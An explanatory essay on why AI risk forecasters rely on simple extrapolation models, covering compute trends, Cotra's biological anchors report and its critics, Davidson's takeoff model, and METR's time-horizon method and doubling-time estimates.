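# Why AI risk forecasters keep using simple extrapolation models they distrust

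## What are these models, and what is puzzling about their use?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates and quote the median, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. The event being forecast varies a good deal. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several events, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, AI taking over AI research, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. "Transformative" and "dangerous" AI are loose names for events of this kind.

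Nobody can directly measure how far away such an event is, so forecasters extrapolate. They pick something they can count, find that it has risen steadily, and project the rise forward. The quantities that matter in AI tend to grow by roughly the same factor each year, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Growth by a constant factor then appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend. Forecasters often state its slope as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double.

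### Three families of model

Compute trend lines track the amount of computation used to train AI systems, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a data dashboard from a research institute, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A longer Epoch AI series, starting in 2010, shows growth of 4.4 times a year, most of it from higher spending. Many forecasters also multiply training compute by the gains from better algorithms to get effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach the same ability, effective compute grows tenfold. These trend lines project how much computation developers will have, but to get a date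 for dangerous AI, someone must also decide how much is enough.

A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI, based on a biological quantity such as the processing rate of the brain. The best-known use of biological anchors is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which combined five of them in a weighted average and compared the result with the growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the last step "simple division". The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s.

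Benchmark extrapolation follows what AI systems can do rather than computation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the most influential trend of this type. It tracks an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because, in their view, the real-world meaning of benchmark scores "remains unclear", and hours of human work are easier to interpret than a percentage. Forecasters now extrapolate other indicators in the same way, including AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

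### The form they share

Each of these models needs a quantity today, a growth rate, and a threshold that someone takes to mark dangerous or transformative AI. If the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, the waiting time follows:

**years to threshold = log(threshold / present value) / log(yearly growth factor)**

The top of the fraction counts how many factors of ten still separate the present from the threshold. The bottom counts how many factors of ten a year's growth supplies. (Any base of logarithm gives the same answer, so one can count in doublings instead.)

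In an invented example, the largest training run today uses 1,000 units of effective compute, that figure grows tenfold a year, and dangerous AI needs 1,000,000 units. The gap is three factors of ten, so the wait is three years. If the forecaster has only today's figure wrong, and it is really 2,000, the date moves less than four months earlier. If growth is instead fivefold, the wait becomes 4.3 years. If the threshold is instead a billion units, the wait becomes six years.

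Working forecasters use models this simple. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a model that applies just these three inputs to coding uplift. The group's members called it the best simple model for predicting when AI will take over coding.

The formula assumes that multiplying task length by a given factor always takes the same amount of time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold steps and take up the same space on a logarithmic axis. A forecaster who sees a steady slope over the first step can't be sure it will continue over the second.

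### Why the threshold is usually the weakest input

Researchers can roughly measure the present value and can fit the growth rate to past data, but the threshold is beyond the range of the data because no AI has crossed it. The AI Futures Project's milestone for coding, for example, is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To use this milestone in the formula, forecasters have to convert a company's preference into hours on METR's scale, and they have no past case to learn from.

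Daniel Kokotajlo had guessed that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the guess to one year because a newly released model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. With Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, that change brings a straight-line forecast forward by about six months. Correcting the present value had a smaller effect. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would delay the same forecast by at most five or six weeks.

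The time horizon may also stop being a meaningful unit before it reaches the threshold. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the time-horizon paper, asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all. He concluded that there is no right answer, because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks are self-contained, mostly drawn from software, and scored by clear rules, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's November 2026 update added some less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable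 Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. If a threshold for automated research has to include designing good evaluations, hours on coding tasks are a doubtful unit for it.

When growth is fast, even a large mistake in the threshold shifts the forecast date only modestly, because the date depends on the threshold's logarithm. At tenfold growth a year, a threshold that is ten times too low makes the date one year too early. At growth of 1.5 times a year, roughly the rate at which AI chips improve per dollar, the same mistake makes it almost six years too early. The threshold is also not always the largest source of error. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biological anchors report missed mainly because it set the growth rate too low. And when forecasters let growth itself speed up, their choice of how much can outweigh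 everything else. Kwa noted that varying a single parameter of this type moves the AI Futures Project's date for the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

### Who makes the forecasts, and who uses them

The field is small and its roles overlap. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project are research groups. METR's purpose is to evaluate AI models, but that work is closely related to forecasting, and METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Funders have made forecasts too. Cotra wrote the biological anchors report while working at what was then Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on AI risk, and later moved to METR. Independent writers such as Zvi Mowshowitz publicly critique the results and often add their own forecast dates.

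The audience for these models is much larger. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the technology world seems on some days to hang on the latest update to METR's graph. Epoch AI advertises that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind and governments worldwide trust its work, though it is also selling consultancy. A firmer example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the points at which the company's AI would call for stronger precautions. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, one of these points is when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as the plausible cause. To apply that test, Anthropic must fit a trend to its own past progress. The AI Futures Project draws policy conclusions from its forecasts. In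 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI is about to take over AI research in 2027, pausing or slowing frontier development is extremely urgent.

### The puzzle

Much rides on these forecasts, so it is puzzling that their makers rely on methods they distrust. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They wrote that METR's time-horizon trend "has its flaws", but in the same sentence called it "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation".

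They relied on the time-horizon trend despite its flaws. They listed four main reasons for the change, all concerning the time horizon: a revised version of METR's data, results for new models, a shorter estimate of the doubling time, and Kokotajlo's lower threshold. Other evidence supported the conclusion they had already drawn from the trend. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release, and events seemed to be running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

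Four months later, the same team wrote more bluntly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In response, they added two more extrapolations, one of coding uplift and one of revenue. Then in November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland's team calculated that AI was responsible for an acceleration of about 1.7 times. Even the team's most aggressive model-based forecast had given that outcome less than a 4% chance. The team responded with a batch of simple models, several of them plain extrapolations, and most pointed to 2027. The same month, Cotra published a calculation that implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and called it "the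 naive extrapolation" in the subtitle.

### Three kinds of distrust

Some of the puzzle comes from the word "distrust", which covers attitudes with very different consequences.

A forecaster may distrust the exact date a model gives. Mowshowitz notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. Kwa admitted having no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, but still stood by the slope of the long-run trend. These positions are consistent because the gap between 3.5 and 6.5 hours is less than one doubling, so it moves a forecast by months, while the slope comes from measurements that span several orders of magnitude. This kind of doubt is a reason to read the whole distribution instead of the median, but not to discard the model.

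Some forecasters also distrust the models' error bars, meaning how widely the models spread probability across possible dates. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the August model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, had made a similar complaint about the biological anchors report, saying its range of dates was too narrow because it treated important inputs as single fixed values. Such doubts can also lead a forecaster to narrow the range. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the August model because three methods of extrapolation had given similar dates.

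Some critics reject the whole method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that the anchors in the biological anchors model meant anything, and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes benchmark extrapolation by comparing it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at four months each would delay a forecast by about 20 months without invalidating it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the growth rate is wrong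 as well as the starting point, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

A forecaster can consistently hold the first kind of distrust and reject the third. This is roughly the position of the AI Futures Project, and of Halstead, who also holds the second kind. The team's doubt about whether any finite time horizon marks an Automated Coder comes closest to rejecting the method, since the formula has no answer without a threshold. But the team applied that doubt only to time horizons. It looked for another quantity with a clearer threshold and extrapolated that instead, which suggests it did not think extrapolation itself was the mistake.

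## How did the biological anchors report turn the brain into a date, and where did it go wrong?

Ajeya Cotra had no data from which to set a threshold, so she tried to get one from biology. The brain is a working general intelligence, so the amount of computation that went into producing it may be a guide to how much developers will need. In a draft report posted in September 2020, Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

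Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains the method step by step. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then estimated when somebody could pay for it.

### Six guesses at the training requirement

Cotra's report has six anchors, though Astral Codex Ten counts five. Two are totals of computation that nature has already done. The lifetime anchor is the brain's computation from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. To estimate it, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm.

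The other four anchors describe training a neural network that processes information at the brain's rate. They rest on a formula that *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes from the report:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P**

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and P times the constant K is the number of examples the model must learn from. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon is about as long as a sentence if the task is answering true-or-false questions about that sentence, but it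 could be months if the task is running a business.

Cotra did not know which horizon a transformative model would need, so she made a separate anchor for each of three ranges. The short horizon runs up to 1,000 subjective seconds (17 minutes), the medium one up to a million (12 days) and the long one up to a billion (32 years). All three take P from the usual ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks. The genome anchor instead sets P to the number of bytes in the human genome and assumes a long horizon.

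Despite the similar name, H is not METR's time horizon: it is the length of one lesson during training.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. She also used her judgement to adjust the biological figures. The lifetime anchor first came out at about 10²⁷ FLOP, which she thought was too low because engineers seldom match nature's efficiency. A figure that low would also have meant that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, already had a substantial chance of being transformative.

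The weighted average of the exponents is about 34.8, close to the medium-horizon anchor alone. Astral Codex Ten notes that this is why deleting all the other anchors barely changes the forecast. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude.

### From the requirement to a date

Cotra then projected three trends to estimate when the required computation would become affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise steeply until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

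Under these assumptions, effective compute after 2025 grows by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, made up of about 1.32 from algorithms, 1.32 from prices and 1.41 from spending. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude at that rate takes about 30 years, which gives 2050 if the count starts in 2020. The full model also includes an early burst of spending, which brings the date forward, and ceilings, which push it back. Its result was still similar, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra quoted the median as 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

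### What Cotra doubted at the time

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" and said she had not pinned down many of the inputs. She had put most of her effort into the structure. She asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media and warned that there might be errors.

She thought the effective horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty, as it could fall anywhere across nine orders of magnitude. She also thought the curve overstated the chance of transformative AI arriving by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She expected it to understate the chance by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

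Cotra was even franker about algorithms, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on them than on any of the model's other three main components. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. They trained six models published between 2012 and 2019, each until it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and recorded how much computation that took. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, which means the computation required halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, a 2013 paper by Grace on six fields of computing, and she did not examine it in detail. She relied on another researcher's impression that it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

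Cotra then lowered the rate, because image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers were working directly to improve. Nobody could work that directly on a transformative model, since none existed, and such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction.

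Two years later she moved her own median to 2040, as Stein-Perlman noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). The most important reason was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, whereas she had earlier pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, a mistake equivalent to about two and a half years of the growth she assumed after 2025. But as a commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out, none of the changes was a plain increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. She left that input, which had the least research behind it, more or less unchanged.

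### What the inputs look like now

Astral Codex Ten used Epoch AI's measurements and a 2025 audit by John Crox to check the growth Cotra had expected, since her median of 2052 can't be scored in 2026. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Physical compute alone grew 3.6 times a year, as fast as she had expected effective compute to grow.

Most of the shortfall came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold Cotra assumed. She was close on spending and hardware prices, though she didn't account for training runs getting longer. According to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, she predicted the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly, and did so before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

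The effect on the date is easiest to see if we assume constant growth from 2020 across twelve orders of magnitude. The second row uses the image-classifier rate that Hernandez and Brown measured, without Cotra's adjustment.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in physical compute per year | Effective compute per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra) | 2.8× | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| 1.7× (image classifiers) | 2.8× | 4.7× | 18 |
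| 3.0× (Epoch AI) | 2.8× | 8.4× | 13 |
| 3.0× (Epoch AI) | 3.6× | 10.7× | 11.7 |

The corrected inputs move the crossing from about 2042 to late 2031, and the algorithmic correction alone accounts for more than eight of those ten years. Cotra's downward adjustment delayed the crossing by less than four years, and without it her estimate of algorithmic progress would still have been far too slow. The larger problem was her evidence, which came from matching AlexNet's performance. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings there, while plenty remained to be found in frontier AI.

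The 3.6 in the first row is a simplification, since Cotra's assumptions imply a slower rate of about 2.5 for the years after 2025. *Takeoff speeds update* compares an observed rate of about 12 with an original 2.5, which Crox took from a successor to Cotra's model. The observed rate is also uncertain. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI more recently estimated, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the crossing takes about ten years.

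There are two reasons to be careful with the faster lines. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than a count of operations, and Crox warns that it may not act as a simple multiplier on compute. The physical trend also has limits. Growth of 3.6 times a year from 10²³ FLOP reaches about 3 × 10²⁹ by the end of the 11.7 years, so the corrected forecast needs the trend to continue to roughly the level, about 10²⁹, where Crox estimates that energy supply could block further growth.

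Compute trends have broken before. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* analysis reported very rapid growth in training compute. Epoch AI later found that this estimate was too aggressive and saw signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. A forecaster who extrapolated that trend would have erred in the opposite direction from Cotra.

### Davidson's extension

In Cotra's model, the trends continue regardless of what AI can do. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, AI progress speeds them up. As AI takes over human tasks, investors put in more money and AI contributes to research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. In the model, each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so research input that grows by a factor of 2.4 each year makes algorithms about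 three times as efficient each year (2.4 to the power of 1.25).

This feedback depends on how much work AI automates before it can do every task. Davidson therefore added another quantity, the gap in effective compute between AI that can do a few tasks and AI that can do all of them, with tasks weighted by economic value. His central guess was that going from 1% of tasks to 20% would take two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% would take another four. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the resulting estimate is about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

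The feedback brought the date forward by about a decade, from 2053 to 2043 by Astral Codex Ten's account. Crox gives about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy. By his account, the corrected growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, and he got to about 2030 by also lowering the threshold from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to 2 × 10³². Astral Codex Ten instead reports that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates, which would mean that better growth figures were enough.

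Crox based the lower figure on existing AI. He guessed that the systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's gap to work out how far they were from 100%. This change alone moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and after allowing for slower future growth and a range of scenarios, he settled on a mean of 2030. He called the threshold change "more debatable" and said that the share of tasks is hard to ground in data. Astral Codex Ten concludes that one bad parameter can ruin a forecast, but Crox attributes only about half of the shift in Davidson's model to growth, and the rest comes from his new guess about the threshold.

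Other forecasters made the same substitution. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model, and his main improvement was to replace the biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute required.

### Yudkowsky and the precedent of Moravec

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to more than the anchors. His 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power exists, how well people understand intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power they need at each level of understanding. Only the first has a trend that forecasters can extend, and not knowing either of the others is enough to spoil the forecast, however good the projection of computing power is.

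He also denied that the brain's computation is a useful reference. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain compensates by doing many things in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow parallel parts can't imitate a long chain of steps. He added that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. He thought someone who really understood intelligence could build it with less computation than the brain uses, and that the brain's figure doesn't indicate how much more someone without that understanding would need.

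Yudkowsky's precedent was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* also compared a computing trend with an estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec worked from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computation scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performed 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and they reached it in 2008. In an invented conversation, Yudkowsky has Moravec predict strong AI for around 2010 and say that errors of a factor of ten in two of the figures would move the date by only about seven years.

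Readers have disputed this account of Moravec. They say he was forecasting hardware, and that he expected human-level computing power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, with only his most aggressive trend line reaching that point as early as 2020 or 2021. Both versions could be right if 2010 was his date for a supercomputer and the 2020s his date for a machine that ordinary researchers could buy. In that case his hardware forecast was good, and he may not have made the failed prediction in that form. The precedent is still a reason not to treat the date when the hardware arrives as the date when AI arrives. Alexander argues that Moravec confused running a mind with training one. The figure of 10¹³ operations a second is the speed needed to run a mind, but developers also have to train it, which takes far more computation. Cotra's formula was an attempt to include that computation.

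Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's report, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued the method for setting limits on when transformative AI would arrive.

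Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI, but Alexander replied in 2026 that none had appeared and that capabilities had kept rising mostly predictably with compute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counters with test-time compute, which means letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, and progress still sped up. A commenter on that post replies that longer reasoning produced about two years of progress, and that beyond a point it costs more than hiring people.

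Cotra's model seems unable to represent test-time compute, because it counts only training compute. But test-time compute has not made training compute irrelevant, as the change Yudkowsky described would have. His prediction about the date has done better than Cotra's. He argued that AI would come well before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find better ones, and the first explanation now looks correct.

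His distrust of the anchors is harder to judge while nobody knows the true requirement. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* objects that nematodes account for over 90% of the evolution anchor. It argues that a method that includes worms gives little reason to trust the other anchors, even if the extremes cancel out. Averaging rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, since five such guesses multiplied together are typically off by less than a factor of five. It doesn't help when a guess is unrelated to the thing being estimated.

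Crox's threshold is a partial check on Cotra's estimate because it doesn't use biology. He assumed 2022 algorithms, while she assumed algorithms from two years earlier, which need more compute. In her terms, his threshold is about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. Her weighted average is about 35 times higher, a difference of about a year and a half at the observed growth rate. But they define the target differently, and Crox's number is also a guess, so the two estimates may be close by chance.

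David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relayed. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient the machine learning of 2020 was than the brain, and chose about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. She compared, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040. If so, they give no reason to start the forecast in 2020 rather than another year. That matters little if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, because twenty years of progress then adds up to about two orders of magnitude. At threefold a year, it adds up to nine and a half, which is most of the gap Cotra was trying to measure. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

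### Nostalgebraist, Hobbhahn and the width of the forecast

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted the report's arithmetic but argued that most of the report was inessential. He thought the model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, would continue. If computing gets cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions of this kind, and that the model was still useful because it turned them into a date.

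Nostalgebraist was wrong about which assumption mattered. Crox estimates that computation per dollar grows 35–60% a year, which is only about an eighth to a fifth of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from spending and algorithms. But nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast came from one paper on image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. That remark has held up better than his main argument. Cotra worried most about the horizon length, which separates the short and long anchors by five orders of magnitude. At the observed growth rate, effective compute covers that gap in about five years, which is less than the algorithmic error shifted her forecast.

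In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn thought that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed. He also complained that her range of dates was too narrow, citing two inputs in particular, the rate of algorithmic progress and the speed of the price decline. Alexander largely agreed. Cotra had discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, but a formal sensitivity analysis with proper distributions might have singled out algorithmic progress. As it was, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

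*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* criticizes the report for too much uncertainty elsewhere. Cotra's distribution for the training requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the comment's author doubted that the report should narrow anyone's views by much. Both complaints can be true, because the model was vague about the training requirement and falsely exact about how fast the field would approach it.

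Hobbhahn's remedy would have helped less than it seems to. If Cotra had used the whole range of halving times she knew of, from 13 to 36 months, the crossing in the simplified example would have fallen between about 2037 and 2042. To reach 2031, she would have had to give real weight to threefold progress a year, which means a halving every seven and a half months. That is much faster than either of the two studies she had found, and no published measurement supported it at the time.

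## How does a benchmark trend become a date?

Cotra's model measured the inputs to AI, so she had to guess how much ability a given amount of computation would produce. Extrapolating from benchmarks avoids that guess, but most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of ability to extend. Early AIs score close to zero, later ones score close to 100%, and after that the scores can't show which AI is better. As *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains, nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2035, because no existing test is hard enough to challenge them.

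*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores may be only ordinal, meaning they show which of two AIs is better but not by how much. If so, a rise from 40% to 50% could reflect a small improvement or an enormous one, and a growth rate calculated from the scores would have no clear meaning.

To address both problems, METR graded tasks by how long they take people. Working time runs from seconds to years, so a single scale can cover both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and AIs that write complex programs. But Fithian's comparison of 3-minute, 30-minute and 5-hour tasks suggests that equal ratios of working time are not equal steps in difficulty.

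### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original 2025 study used about 170 tasks. Version 1.1, introduced in early 2026, has 228, including 66 very short ones. The short tasks let METR measure models from before 2023, which failed at almost everything longer.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is. If METR has no usable human times for a task, an expert estimates its length.

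Next, an AI attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alex Barry sets out the formula, which simplifies to:

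**probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. METR fits h and β separately for each AI, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the result.

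The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, it is:

**80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)**

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve is shallow, so doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 would lower the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. The shallow slope also makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely, because an error of five percentage points in the success rate near the middle of the curve changes h by about 40%.

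A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AIs usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an AI's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

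METR's choice of curve is partly a matter of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same method to mathematical programming problems, and also tried a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves gave similar rankings of the AIs and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper describes such horizons as summaries of one benchmark and cautions against reading them as universal constants of a model.

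### From a time horizon to a date

The last step is a regression. METR plots the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

**log₂(h) = a + b × release date**

Logarithms to base 2 count doublings. If dates are in months, b is the number of doublings per month and 1/b is the doubling time. To forecast when AI will reach some threshold H, the forecaster finds where the line reaches that height:

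**date = (log₂(H) − a) / b**

Fithian notes that the calculation doesn't use release dates until this step. The method therefore doesn't build exponential growth into the horizons, and METR found the straight line in the data. But the regression doesn't explain why the line should stay straight.

Applying the simple waiting-time formula to one recent AI gives nearly the same answer and is easier to follow. METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A common threshold is a working month of 167 hours, which is about 35 times as long, or 5.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI reaches the threshold 36 months after that release, in late 2028. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the wait is 18 months, until mid-2027.

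Both doubling times come from METR. The seven-month figure describes the long-run trend from 2019 to early 2025, and the 3.6-month figure comes from the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The estimate was already shortening by August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

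After version 1.1 came out, *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post attributed the speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of developers' computation and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's latest figure shows no slowdown so far.

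Forecasters have to judge which stretch of the past to use, because the regression doesn't determine it. A forecaster who thinks reinforcement learning has permanently changed the pace will fit a line to the recent data, while one who thinks it was a one-time gain will prefer the longer period. In the example, that choice moves the date by almost a year and a half.

Uncertainty about the starting point also affects the date. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

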